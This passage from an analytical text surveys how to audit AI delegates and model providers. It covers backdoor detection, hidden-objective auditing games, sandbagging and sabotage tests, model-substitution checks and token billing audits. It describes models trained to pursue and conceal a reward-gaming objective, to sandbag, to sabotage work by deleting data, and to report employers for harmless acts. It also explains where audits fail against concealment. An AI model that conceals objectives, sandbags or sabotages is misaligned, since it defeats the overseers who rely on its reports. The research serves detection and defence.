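Bullwinkel and colleagues compared the scanner with ICLScan, a method that needs only queries. ICLScan puts examples of a made-up backdoor into the prompt and measures how readily the model adopts it, because models that already have a backdoor tend to adopt another more easily. The tester must know which bad behaviour to look for. Even with the exact words "I HATE YOU" in its prompts, ICLScan detected backdoors in 13 of 36 models, compared with 31 for the scanner. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale*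 (2026) states that the scanner needs the model's files and does not work on models that customers can reach only through a provider's interface. The pump firm would therefore have to ask its provider to run it.

The scanner also depends on the model having memorised its poisoned examples. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, found only weak signs of memorisation in a model they had backdoored themselves. Their method trains a clean public model to reproduce the suspect model's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts are very unlikely to include the trigger, so the copy learns the suspect model's ordinary behaviour but not the hidden behaviour. The tester then looks for prompts on which the two models' internal activity differs.

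One of Haselhorst and colleagues' models quoted Voldemort whenever a user wrote obsessively about Harry Potter. The method is useful because prompts related to the trigger also show a difference, so the tester can find the subject without guessing the trigger. The researchers ranked 518 groups of prompts by this difference and scored the top ten, with 1 for a perfect ranking. The eight models with planted backdoors scored between 0.30 and 0.74, while a random order would score about 0.01 or 0.02. If the pump firm's delegate had a trigger connected with Kessler, letters about Kessler might also rank near the top.

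The scores show that the method ranks related prompts highly when the pool contains some. They are weaker evidence that an ordinary pool would contain any, because Haselhorst and colleagues added a few groups of related prompts by hand. The researchers also tried to defeat the method by training a backdoored model to resemble the clean one, but could not suppress the difference without weakening the backdoor. That test covers one natural kind of evasion, and the white-box theorems show that for some models no efficient method of this sort can work.

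A firm may not need to find the trigger if it can detect when the trigger takes effect. Researchers have done this with a probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal activity as input. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that probes flagged imminent misbehaviour in sleeper agents with an AUROC above 99 per cent, which means that a probe scores a random triggered prompt higher than a random normal one more than 99 times in 100. Researchers could train the probes on general contrasts unrelated to the trigger.

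Such a probe cannot rule out a backdoor before a delegate is deployed, because it has nothing to flag until a trigger arrives. It has to run on every letter the delegate receives. If one letter in a million contains a trigger and the probe wrongly flags one normal letter in a thousand, it will raise about 1,000 false alarms for each real one. That may be acceptable if a flag only sends the order to a person for approval.

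Once the trigger is known, the mechanism is easier to study. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examined models that continue English text in French or German after a fixed trigger. Some features of the models' internal activity distinguished triggered prompts from normal ones almost perfectly, but the features that best detected the trigger did not necessarily control the response. Suppressing certain other features stopped the models from switching language, and activating some of them caused the switch without the trigger.

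## A model trained with a hidden objective, and the teams that audited it

Researchers at Anthropic trained a language model to pursue an objective and keep it secret, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with the model. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein et al., 2025) describes this "auditing game". Because the researchers had planted the objective, they could check the teams' answers, which nobody can do with an ordinary model.

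### One objective behind many habits

Developers often train a language model with a reward model, a second model that scores answers in place of human graders. Reward models make mistakes, and a model in training can learn to exploit those mistakes. The planted objective was to give whatever answers reward models rate highly, even if users would not want them.

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, repeated the three stages of training on Llama 3.3 70B, a model with published weights. In the first stage, the model learned from invented documents describing 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as giving higher scores to answers that recommend films or put a country's population in brackets after its name. The second stage trained it to exploit most of these biases, and the third trained it to resist questions about why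 it did so. Concealment was part of the objective, because one of the invented biases was that reward models give extremely low scores to answers that admit such flaws.

The researchers left five biases out of the second stage, but the model began to exploit those more too. It had therefore learned something more general than a set of individual behaviors.

Anyone reading a log could see the model's individual habits, such as ending an answer about photosynthesis with a film recommendation. But an auditor who had listed twenty of these habits could not predict the next one without knowing the objective. With the objective, the auditor could predict it by working out what else the model believes reward models score highly. The objective is a short description of the policy that also covers histories nobody has tried, and a principal with a hidden-type problem lacks such a description.

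### What the four teams could see

Three of the four teams, all of which could inspect the model's weights and training data, discovered the objective. The fourth could only query the model and failed. The successful teams' methods included searching the training data and writing prompts meant to make the model reveal the objective. They also used sparse autoencoders, which break down a model's internal activity at each token into a small number of features, many of them with a recognisable meaning.

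Four teams are too few to separate the effect of access from that of skill. The winning teams also had both the model's weights and its training data, so the result does not show which mattered more. Anthropic later gave AI agents the same game, and its *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) reports that interpretability tools and a search of the training data were both key to winning. The training data was unusually helpful here because it contained documents that described the biases outright. If the pump firm's delegate had picked up a preference for Kessler from thousands of ordinary purchase orders, no single document would have stated that preference.

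Queries did reveal some information about the biases. When Marks and colleagues had the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply, 1.2 per cent of the samples contained such information. When the model continued a text that described the assistant in the third person, 11.4 per cent did. At those rates, an auditor would need about 250 samples of the first kind, or 25 of the second, for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one that did, and she would still have to recognise it.

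In the replication, both methods almost always failed after the third stage of training, although that stage had targeted neither of them. What queries can reveal therefore depends on how far the concealment training generalises. One feature in the model's internal activity was still active wherever the model exploited a bias, whether by quoting a population or recommending a film, and also on the documents that described the biases. However, the researchers knew what to look for, and in the original Llama model the same feature responds mainly to chemistry and technology. They are unsure whether it would have helped a team without that knowledge.

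### From an odd answer to its cause

An audit usually starts with a suspicion or an odd answer. The auditor proposes a trait that would explain it, looks for a query on which rival explanations predict different answers, and runs that query many times.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, automated the whole sequence in a system called CHIVE. It draws 30 answers to each of tens of thousands of prompts, and an AI investigator picks out something unexpected. In one case, Gemma-3-27B was explaining a program with a function called randomNum(max, min), which returns whole numbers from 2 to 11 when the inputs are 10 and 2. The model gave a wrong range, such as 2 to 9, in 26 of 30 answers.

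The model might have been bad at this arithmetic, or the names "max" and "min" might have misled it. Renaming the inputs "a" and "b" separates these explanations because it leaves the arithmetic unchanged. Asking about more functions with the original names would not separate them. After the renaming, the error appeared in only 1 of 30 answers, so the names had misled the model. CHIVE runs 5 to 15 such experiments on each odd behaviour, and a separate judge then scores how well they support the explanation. An investigation costs about one or two dollars.

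The same reasoning applies to the hidden objective. An auditor who has noticed the film recommendations might conclude that the model just tends to recommend films. To test this, she could show it an invented report that reward models give higher scores to answers that mention rivers. If rivers then turn up in its answers, that tendency cannot fully explain its behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues included a test of this kind in their replication. An auditor with white-box access can also suppress one of the model's internal features and see whether the behaviour stops.

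Auditors who don't have an odd answer to start from need to search more broadly. The tool in Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) gives an auditing model a short instruction in plain English, for example to pose as a hospital administrator whose files contain a compromising memo. The auditing model then simulates everyone and everything the target interacts with, including its software tools. If one approach fails, the auditing model can roll the conversation back and try another. A judge model scores each transcript on 36 dimensions so that people can read the worst ones first.

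In a trial on 14 models with 111 instructions, some models working for fictional companies tried to report their employers for wrongdoing. They sometimes did so even when the "wrongdoing" was putting sugar in candy or dumping clean water in the ocean. These harmless cases help distinguish models that weigh the harm, which would have nothing to report, from models that report because the story resembles one about wrongdoing.

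Petri's invented scenarios can look artificial, which matters if a model behaves better when it recognises a test. *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) measured how hard Petri's transcripts were to distinguish from real use. In audits for cheating on coding tasks, giving the auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and code raised the average realism score from 4.6 to 32.8 per cent, but the rate of cheating did not change significantly.

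### AI agents as auditors

Researchers can measure an AI agent's success rate at an auditing game because the agent can start afresh any number of times, whereas a human team knows the answer after playing once. Anthropic's investigator agent solved the game of Marks and colleagues in 13 per cent of its attempts. It tended to stick to its first idea, and when Anthropic ran many copies in parallel and pooled their findings, the rate rose to 42 per cent. The agent may do less well on new cases, since Anthropic had also used this game to develop it. A second agent, which searched broadly for troubling behaviour, found seven of ten planted traits, but a person had to review the many transcripts it produced.

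Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) compared tools more systematically in *AuditBench*. They planted each of 14 traits, such as flattery or a quiet preference for Russia's interests, in four versions of a model, which gave 56 models. The versions differed in how the model was trained to have the trait and how it was trained not to disclose it. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools.

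| What the agent could use besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Having the model continue raw text, with another model writing the prompts | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's messages, with the same help | 53.2% |
| Starting the model's answer for it, with the same help | 51.6% |
| Summaries of Petri transcripts | 30.9% |
| Altering internal activity to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

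The three best methods only query the model. This need not contradict the four teams' result, because "black-box access" covers very different permissions. A customer's chat interface may not allow any of the three methods, which would leave the customer with the 35.5 per cent success rate in the first row. The agent also had no training data to search, and Haiku is a small model that may not make full use of white-box tools. On models that had learned their trait from documents and had the weaker concealment training, five white-box tools raised the success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on average. On models with the stronger concealment training, the agent did slightly worse with the same tools than with chat alone.

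One planted trait resembles a preference for Kessler. The model gave only positive feedback to people who said they were Anthropic researchers, and normal feedback to everyone else. The agent rarely found this through chat, and no white-box tool helped. But when the agent had the model write users' messages, the model invented users from Anthropic, so the agent knew where to look. With this method, it found the trait in 15 of 16 attempts on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. The pump firm could similarly have its delegate write letters from suppliers and count how many it signs as Kessler.

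White-box evidence did help with another trait, scepticism about AI regulation. In one version of the model, chat revealed it in only 1 of 16 attempts. A sparse autoencoder showed features for regulation and AI governance, so the agent asked about those subjects and found the trait 8 times. Having the model continue raw text revealed it 15 times.

The agent succeeds in AuditBench if at least one of its ten final guesses is right. Because wrong guesses carry no penalty and all 56 models have a hidden behavior, the success rates don't measure how often the agent would report one in a model that has none.

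### When some of the suspects are innocent

The four teams also knew there was something to find. A team in that position can keep looking until it succeeds, but someone auditing an ordinary model has to decide when to stop. One way to address this is to include sound models in the game without telling the auditors which ones they are.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested auditors at the UK's AI Security Institute on five models, two of which had learned to sandbag, or conceal an ability during a test. The opposing team could give models harmless oddities, such as frequent double negatives, to cause false alarms. After up to 160 person-hours with transcripts, prompts and probes, the auditors had flagged one of the sandbaggers and all three of the other models. A flagged model therefore had a 25 per cent chance of being a sandbagger, compared with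 40 per cent for a model picked at random. Five models are too few to estimate an error rate, but the result shows that a determined developer can make an audit less accurate than picking models at random.

The auditors could then also train the models. Training on a single correct example of a task restored the sandbaggers' full performance on it. But this sometimes also improved models that had not been sandbagging, so improvement did not prove sandbagging. The auditors classified two of the five models correctly with this method. A principal who only wants the work done well could train every model on the example without finding out which ones had been sandbagging.

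The auditors did much better in a second game. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a light version of the audit that Anthropic runs before releasing a model. Three of the five models had learned to sabotage Anthropic's own work, for example by deleting data, and the other two had not. A researcher using Petri classified all five correctly within two hours. He put the chance of sabotage above 97 per cent for the saboteurs and below 50 per cent for the others.

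Petri's own reports exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Petri had produced about 2,100 transcripts, and all five models often behaved a little strangely, so averages and summaries hid clear cases of sabotage by the other two saboteurs. The researcher found those cases by reading the highest-scoring transcripts.

The saboteurs had not been trained to hide from an audit, whereas Taylor's opposing team had built its sandbaggers to escape detection. Together, the games suggest that audits can tell sound models from unsound ones that do not hide, but there is little evidence that they can do so when a developer has trained the model to hide.

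### Planted traits and natural ones

Another objection is that researchers planted all these traits, so the results may not carry over to traits that arise by accident. Planting could make an audit too easy, because training on one narrow trait leaves easily read traces in a model's internal activity. Planting could also make an audit too hard. Taylor and colleagues note that their sandbagging models did not need to reason about their strategy, so the auditors could not catch them by reading a chain of thought.

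The way researchers plant a trait also matters, according to *The Model Organism Lottery: Model Organism Interpretability Strongly Depends on Training Methodology* (2026). A "model organism" is a model with a planted trait. *How to train your model organism* (2026) reports audits of medical models with planted biases about race, gender or age. The success of black-box audits had a correlation of 0.79 with how often a model mentioned its own bias, so a high success rate may mean only that the model mentioned its bias often.

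The usual argument for planting a behaviour is that a test of auditors needs a known answer. CHIVE partly removes this need. Nobody planted the mistake about randomNum, but anyone can check whether renaming the inputs fixes it. Karvonen and colleagues used thousands of such natural behaviours to test three tools that read a model's internal activity. They gave an AI agent a transcript and a proposed change to the prompt, and asked it to predict whether the change would affect the behaviour. None of the tools improved the agent's predictions, although the same kinds of tools had helped with planted traits.

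They suggest this is because a planted trait often shows up as an out-of-place concept, such as a secret word that appears nowhere in the prompt, whereas the cause of a natural behaviour is usually in the prompt. The tools detected both the cause and the behaviour but hardly ever the link between them. One tool, which describes internal activity in ordinary sentences, stated the link for only 0.6 per cent of the changes that had an effect.

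An auditor does not need the tools for these behaviours, because she can run the changed prompt. She needs them when no change to the prompt would give her the answer, for example when she suspects that a model silently recognised a test. The tools' failure on easier cases is a reason to distrust them on these harder ones, though not proof that they fail there. The tools are also changing quickly. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, extended the sentence-writing tool so that it did better on auditing tasks and produced fewer false claims, but found that training it for longer could make it worse at some of those tasks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, predicts that a capable agent with many different tools would leave a model little room to hide deception, but acknowledges that current tools of this kind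 have not clearly helped such agents.

Audits of real models have also found behaviors that nobody planted. Anthropic's agents noticed that two copies of Claude Opus 4, left to talk to each other, very often drifted into what the company calls "spiritual bliss". This shows that agents can find more than what researchers have hidden, but without a known set of behaviors to check against, nobody can tell how much the agents missed.

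### Proving that a trait is absent

Formal verification can in principle show that a model lacks a trait, which an audit based on queries or internal clues cannot do. It treats the network as a mathematical function and proves that its output meets a condition for every input in a stated range.

Consider a toy network that decides whether to buy from Kessler. Its only input x is the premium that Kessler charges over the cheapest rival, so 0.1 means 10 per cent. It has two ReLU units,

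h₁ = max(0, 0.2 − x) and h₂ = max(0, x − 0.3),

and it buys from Kessler if 3h₁ + h₂ − 0.4 is positive. The firm wants a proof that it never does so at a premium between 10 and 50 per cent.

A quick method bounds each unit separately. Over this range h₁ is at most 0.1 and h₂ at most 0.2, so the score is at most 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.4 = 0.1, which does not rule out a purchase. A slower method splits the range according to which units are active. Below 0.2 only h₁ is active, and the score is at most −0.1. Between 0.2 and 0.3 neither is active, and the score is −0.4. Above 0.3 only h₂ is active, and the score is at most −0.2. These cases cover every premium in the range, including those nobody would think to test.

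With 300 units there could be up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, cases, although a good program can discard most of them in large groups. In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz and colleagues proved properties of networks of this size, which had five inputs and were part of a system for preventing aircraft collisions. They also showed that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every network. Later programs such as α,β-CROWN can handle some image classifiers with millions of weights. They mostly prove robustness, meaning that no change below a certain size to a particular picture alters the classifier's answer.

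A language model's billions of weights make it hard to verify, but stating the condition to verify is harder. Proving that a model never favours Kessler would require a mathematical definition of the letters that make Kessler the best choice. Robustness is easier to define, but a proof that small changes to one letter leave the order unchanged would not cover the next letter. If secure digital signatures exist, no program can efficiently verify every network, because a forger could use such a program to work out a backdoor's signature one digit at a time.

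The pump firm could still get a useful proof if a small network made the decision. Its language model could copy prices from the suppliers' letters into a form, and the small network could use the form to choose a supplier. Eight prices with 10,000 possible values each give 10³² possible forms, which is far too many to test, but a proof might still be able to cover them all. The proof would not cover the copying, so a language model that favoured Kessler could still copy a rival's price incorrectly.

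## A provider that serves a different model from the one tested

The pump firm has tested a single policy, which it can reach only through a provider's endpoint, an internet address that takes requests for a named model and returns answers. If the provider starts answering some requests with a cheaper model, an untested model will place some of the firm's orders.

If the provider serves a different model from the one tested, the firm partly mistakes the provider's action for the delegate's type. Saig, Einav and Talgam-Cohen (2024), in *Incentivizing Quality Text Generation via Statistical Contracts*, call this substitution moral hazard. Customers pay by the token and can't see which model the provider runs, so the provider gains by running a cheaper one. Holmström's model fits the provider much better than it fits the delegate, because the provider pays for computing, keeps what it saves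 and can pay a penalty.

A provider sometimes swaps models for innocent reasons. It may send requests to another version of a model when the first is busy. It may also quantise a model, which means rounding the weights to fewer digits so that the model needs less hardware. The customer cannot see either change directly.

### Testing whether two endpoints serve the same model

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare a sample of answers from an endpoint with a sample from the genuine model. Suppose the question is what to make a part from, and the answer is one word. The genuine model says "steel" 80 per cent of the time and "brass" 20 per cent, while the endpoint says each half the time. Two answers from the genuine model agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Two from the endpoint agree with probability 0.50, and so do one from each. The distance between the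 two is

0.68 + 0.50 − 2 × 0.50 = 0.18.

If both served the same model, the three probabilities would be equal and the distance would be zero. For longer answers, the test counts the positions where two answers have the same token.

Two samples from the same model also differ a little by chance. To allow for this, the tester can pool the two samples, split them at random into two new groups and recalculate the distance, repeating this perhaps 1,000 times. The endpoint fails if the original distance is larger than 95 per cent of the recalculated distances. An endpoint that serves the tested model would still fail about one time in twenty.

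In simulations with 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, the test had a median power (the probability of flagging an endpoint that differs) of 77.4 per cent against quantised and otherwise altered models. In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues applied a stricter version to 31 endpoints at nine companies that offered Meta's Llama models, and 11 failed. If all 31 had served Meta's models unaltered, fewer than one would be expected to fail by chance at the significance level they used. Each audit cost less than a dollar. A failure does not prove that the provider swapped the model, since a wrong setting can also change the answers. But some endpoints' answers differed more from those of Meta's weights than a different model's would have.

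This comparison needs the genuine model. Meta publishes its weights, but many developers do not, and the best reference for their models is the developer's own endpoint. To check the developer itself, the pump firm could save the answers from its original tests, ask the same questions every month and compare the answers. This would detect a change of model but would not show whether the new one is worse. But a provider could recognise the repeated questions and send only those to the old model, much as Volkswagen's defeat device recognised emissions tests. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) call this benchmark evasion in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*

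### Swapping one answer in ten

A dishonest provider could make detection harder by swapping only some of the answers. If a share ρ of them comes from the substitute, the distance shrinks to ρ² times its full value, because it is a sum of squared differences. In the example, swapping 10 per cent of the answers instead of all of them reduces the distance from 0.18 to 0.0018. Cai and colleagues mixed answers from a Llama model with answers from its quantised version. When 20 per cent came from the quantised version, the test flagged the mixture hardly more often than it would flag an endpoint serving only the original model.

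The usual alternatives did no better at detecting quantisation. Classifiers trained to tell the original models' text from the quantised models' text were right about half the time, no better than guessing. Quantisation barely changed scores on standard tests. Asking a model to identify itself revealed at most its family, and a hidden instruction to claim another name usually worked. Even with random sampling switched off, the same model never gave exactly the same answers on different services in 100 queries, so a mismatch is weak evidence that a provider has substituted another model.

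*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) looks for individual answers that do not fit the claimed model. For each answer, the method calculates how surprising the words are under that model, compared with what the model typically writes. Honest providers use different settings, which make the whole batch more or less surprising, so the method first finds the setting that best fits the batch. It then counts the answers that still stand out by more than three standard deviations. It flags an endpoint if the count exceeds a threshold of five to eight answers in 200, depending on the model and the length of the answers.

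Mei and colleagues' test had a false-alarm rate of at most 6.9 per cent on 26 honest endpoints. With 10 per cent of the answers swapped and 200 requests, its power was at least 69 per cent in 13 of 16 settings. Gao and colleagues' test, adapted to allow for the same range of honest settings, had no power in the two cases that Mei and colleagues compared. But when the answers were long, Mei and colleagues' test had at most 7 per cent power against one substitute, the previous release of the same model served from its developer's platform, even with a quarter of the answers swapped. A provider that quietly keeps some customers on the previous release may therefore be the hardest to catch.

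The method also requires the claimed model's weights. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) describes an audit that relies on the returned text and is meant to ignore honest changes of settings. It flagged a different base model 78 per cent of the time and a slight change in sampling randomness 8 per cent of the time. It also flagged a change in the same model's reasoning effort 61 per cent of the time. Those flags are false alarms by the audit's own standard, but a customer who paid for careful reasoning would want to know about such a change.

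### Resellers

The strongest evidence of swapping concerns resellers, which pass customers' requests on to a developer and can read and change them on the way. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (*Real Money, Fake Models*, 2026) found 17 unofficial services whose addresses appeared in the code of 187 research papers. They audited 24 endpoints, covering eight models at each of three services, by comparing answers to set questions with the known response patterns of many models. Eleven endpoints appeared to serve a different model from the one advertised.

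To measure their method's error rates, the researchers built six endpoints whose models they knew. The method wrongly flagged honest endpoints 3 per cent of the time and missed 5 per cent of swaps, compared with 4.7 and 18.7 per cent for Gao and colleagues' test. At a 3 per cent error rate, 24 honest endpoints would produce fewer than one false alarm on average, so errors of that size cannot explain the eleven flagged. Saving money cannot explain all eleven either, because in two cases the apparent substitute was a larger model than the advertised one and would have saved the reseller nothing.

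Serving the right model doesn't guarantee good results. All three services appeared to serve the real Gemini 2.5 Flash, but its accuracy on medical exam questions was about 37 per cent on those services and 84 per cent on Google's own endpoint. One service seemed to replace GPT-4o mini with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. A customer who checked only scores on a hard science test would have missed the substitution, because the two models score within two points of each other. On a mathematics contest, the substitute gets 3 per cent and the real model gets 14.

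Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *What the Middleman Delivers*, tested 20 resellers of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 with factual questions that these models answer correctly and cheaper models tend to miss. They flagged seven of the ten resellers that charged less than the official price and two of the ten that did not. A gap that large would arise by chance about 7 times in 100, and the sample was not random. When they repeated the tests 11 to 18 days later, 7 of 35 reseller-model pairs had gained or lost a flag, so one audit before signing a contract is not enough.

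Four resellers also returned tool calls in the first round, although the request had switched tools off. A purchasing delegate's tool call may be an order for 10,000 bearings, so the pump firm should enforce limits on tool use in its own software rather than rely on the endpoint.

### Bills for tokens that nobody sees

The provider also counts the tokens it charges for. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (2025) treats this as a principal-agent problem. The same text can often be divided into tokens in several ways. If the model generated "bearings" as one token and the provider reports "bear" and "ings", the customer pays twice as much for the same word. Charging by the character removes the incentive to do this, because the customer can count the characters.

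Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez (2025), in *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models*, designed an audit for providers that keep charging per token. A trusted outsider sends queries one at a time until the accumulated evidence is strong enough. In their experiments, the audit detected a misreporting provider after fewer than about 70 answers, with less than a 5 per cent chance of accusing an honest one.

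Neither remedy covers text that the customer never receives. Many models reason at length before they answer, and their providers hide most of that reasoning but charge for it. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) quotes OpenAI's and Google's documentation to this effect. *CoIn* (2025) reports that hidden tokens often outnumber visible ones by ten to one, and proposes that the provider commit to a coded fingerprint of every hidden token so that an auditor can check the count by inspecting a few of them. But *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025) points out that a provider could add an instruction to think in as many steps as possible. The model would then actually produce the extra tokens, so the count would be correct. *Token Inflation* (2026) finds a general weakness in audits whose evidence comes from the provider.

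For identical requests, five of the resellers that Wu and colleagues tested reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official endpoint did. At $5 per million tokens, 60,000 extra tokens would add 30 cents to each request. The resellers could be adding instructions to each request, or they could be reporting tokens that were never processed.

Checking that an invoice matches the reported token counts does not settle the matter, because those counts may be wrong. Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, calculate each request's expected cost by multiplying the numbers of new, stored and output tokens by their published prices. They also count the tokens themselves, and in an audit of ten resellers they found both billing errors and undisclosed model substitutions. At the six services where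 Wu and colleagues could see the account balance, the charges matched the reported tokens to the cent, even at the one whose token count included the unexplained surplus.

### Paying for measured quality

Saig and colleagues propose that the customer pay according to an automatic evaluation of the answers. Suppose a good model costs the provider 4 cents per answer and a cheap one 1 cent. An automatic check passes 90 per cent of the good model's answers and 60 per cent of the cheap one's. If the pump firm pays a flat 4 cents, the provider runs the cheap model and keeps 3. If the firm pays w cents for each pass and nothing for a failure, the provider prefers the good model when

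0.9w − 4 ≥ 0.6w − 1,

so w must be at least 10. The firm then pays 9 cents per answer on average for something that costs 4 to produce. The other 5 are the provider's agency rent. If the better answers are worth less than 8 cents more to the firm, it should knowingly buy the cheap model for 1 cent.

The rent falls if the firm judges several answers together and pays only when all of them pass.

| Answers judged together | Payment if all pass | Average payment per answer |
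|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 cents | 9.0 cents |
| 2 | 13.3 cents | 5.4 cents |
| 3 | 17.5 cents | 4.3 cents |

Mixing the two models within a batch earns the provider less than using either one throughout, so this contract also discourages partial swapping. This assumes that the provider does not mind risk and that the checks are independent.

In each row, the average payment for the batch is

Δ / (1 − q/p),

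where Δ is what the provider would save on the batch by using the cheap model, p is the chance that a good batch passes and q the chance that a cheap one does. The payment depends on how well the check distinguishes the two models, as in a statistical test. Saig and colleagues prove an exact correspondence between the best contracts of this kind and the best hypothesis tests. Their contracts do not require the customer to know the provider's costs. In the example, a firm that knows only that the saving is at most 3 cents per answer can pay 10 cents per pass and be safe. If the true saving is 2.4 cents, 8 would have been enough. In their experiments, such caution cost the customer little.

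Adding a penalty for failure works even better. If the provider earns 5 cents for every pass and refunds 5 for every failure, it collects 4 cents on average with the good model and 1 with the cheap one. Either amount just covers the cost of running that model, so the provider is indifferent between them and may as well use the good one. The firm then pays the same average price as it would if it could see which model ran. A slightly larger reward and refund would make the provider strictly prefer the good model.

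The formula also illustrates the informativeness principle. If both models pass equally often, q equals p, the denominator is zero, and no payment makes the provider choose the good one. The model name printed on each answer is uninformative in this way, since the provider can print the same name whichever model it runs. The automatic check is informative only about what it measures. As in the salesman's case, if the check scores prices and ignores delivery terms, the provider can save money by serving a model that handles delivery terms less carefully, without losing any payment.

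### Contracts that buy a second opinion

Some signals are too expensive to collect every time. In *Clause for Concern*, Garbuz, Procaccia and colleagues consider a customer who buys computer code from an AI service. The customer can check at almost no cost whether the code runs, which gives some evidence of which model wrote it. Paying a skilled programmer to read the code gives better evidence. The contract specifies in advance which results of the first check lead to a reading by the programmer, and what the provider earns after each outcome.

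Inspection can cost as much as the customer and provider would together gain from the good model. In one of their examples, careful work costs the provider 1 and is worth 2 to the customer, so the two could gain 1 together. Careless work costs nothing and is worth nothing. The free signal is the same in both cases, and an inspection that reveals the truth costs 1. To get careful work, the customer has to spend 1 on inspection and 1 on payment, which leaves her with nothing.

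Random inspection seems to solve this. Suppose she inspects with probability r, pays 1/r if she finds careful work, and otherwise pays nothing. The provider still expects to earn 1 for careful work, but she now spends only r on inspections and keeps 1 − r. With one inspection in a hundred and a payment of 100, she keeps 0.99. Holmström's rare checks relied on a huge penalty instead of a huge payment. She could always do slightly better by inspecting less often and paying more, but if she never inspected, the provider would have no reason to work carefully. So there is no best contract, and Garbuz and colleagues prove this for their model in general.

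A real provider is unlikely to accept a one-in-a-million chance of a million-fold payment, especially if the customer decides when to hold the draw. One of the paper's remedies is to forbid paying more after an inspection than without one. In this example, the customer must then pay at least 1/r whenever she does not inspect or the work turns out well. Her gain is 2 − 1/r − r, which reaches its maximum of zero at r = 1. A best contract exists again under this rule, but the customer loses everything she had gained from random inspection.

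### Proving which model ran

A provider can also make its action observable, for example by publishing the weights. The firm can then run the model on its own machines, where the provider cannot substitute a different one. If the firm keeps using the provider's endpoint, it can use the published weights as a reference for tests, but they do not show which model the endpoint runs.

A hash is a short code calculated from a file, in this case the model's weights, and changing a single weight changes the hash. The provider can disclose the hash while keeping the weights secret. Matching hashes by themselves prove only that two files are the same, so a provider could quote the right hash while running a different model.

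Attested hardware closes that gap. A special chip runs the model in a sealed area, hashes the software and weights it has loaded, and signs the result with a key that the provider cannot read. The customer then relies on the chip's manufacturer instead of the provider. Cai and colleagues measured how much this slows a small Llama model. With one request at a time, it produced 15 per cent fewer tokens per second. With 64 at once, which is closer to commercial use, it produced 3 per cent fewer. They consider this the most robust protection, but providers have to offer it, and someone has to publish or verify the hashes.

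A mathematical proof that a given model produced a given answer would not require trusting a chip. Producing such a proof was far too slow in the early work that Gao and colleagues cite, where proving one prediction of a small image model took 41 minutes.

| Commitment | What it proves | What it leaves open | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published weights | What the named model is | Which model an endpoint runs | The provider gives its model away |
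| Hash | That two files are identical | Whether the endpoint uses the file | Almost nothing |
| Attested hardware | That the chip loaded the file with this hash | Whether the chip's maker is reliable | 3 to 15 per cent of output |
| Mathematical proof | That this model gave this answer | Nothing about which model ran | Minutes for even a small model in early work |

With attested hardware, the pump firm does not need to see the weights. It can run its tests on the sealed chip, record the hash, write it into the contract and have its software refuse answers that come with a different hash. Every update changes the hash, even one that repairs a safety fault, so the firm must either retest the updated model or keep the fault. Keeping the same hash also keeps any backdoor the provider put in before the tests.

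If the firm paid bonuses for quality only to influence the provider's choice of model, it should stop once the hash establishes which model ran, as with the perfect record of the repairman's effort. Quality is still evidence about actions the hash does not cover, such as the provider dropping part of a long conversation before the model reads it.

Billing requires a different kind of record. Du, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Where Did My Tokens Go?*, have the provider sign a receipt for each request it accepts. The receipt ties the charge to the registered model and its pricing rule. The receipts also expose a middleman who counts a genuine one twice. In tests on five models, the system ran at 94 to 107 per cent of normal speed and added about 60 milliseconds per request. Its auditor rejected all 1,600 forged claims, even though each carried a valid signature.

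### Who bears the loss

Suppose the delegate sends one supplier's confidential drawings to a rival, and the supplier sues. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, apply American agency and tort law to such cases. The pump firm may be liable for negligent selection if it chose the delegate without reasonable care, and for negligent supervision if it failed to monitor the delegate. It may also be vicariously liable, that is, responsible for what its agent did on the job even if the firm itself was careful. A firm is usually not vicariously liable for the acts of an independent contractor, and courts decide whether an agent is one by looking at the contract and how much control the firm had.

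The supplier could instead treat the delegate as a defective product and sue any company in the supply chain, usually without having to prove carelessness. Gabison and Xian note that software has features of both a product and a service, and that more autonomous agents are closer to services. But many legal scholars prefer product liability, partly because a language model, unlike a human agent, cannot consent to act for anyone.

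Under one economic principle, the loss falls on whoever could have avoided it at the lowest cost. For a defect in the model, that is normally the provider, because customers can rarely find the defect and cannot repair it. Providers object that they cannot foresee how customers will use their models. The pump firm, for example, may have given the delegate drawings that the delegate did not need. Gabison and Xian conclude that the two sides should divide such risks by contract, once legislators and courts have settled the default rules.

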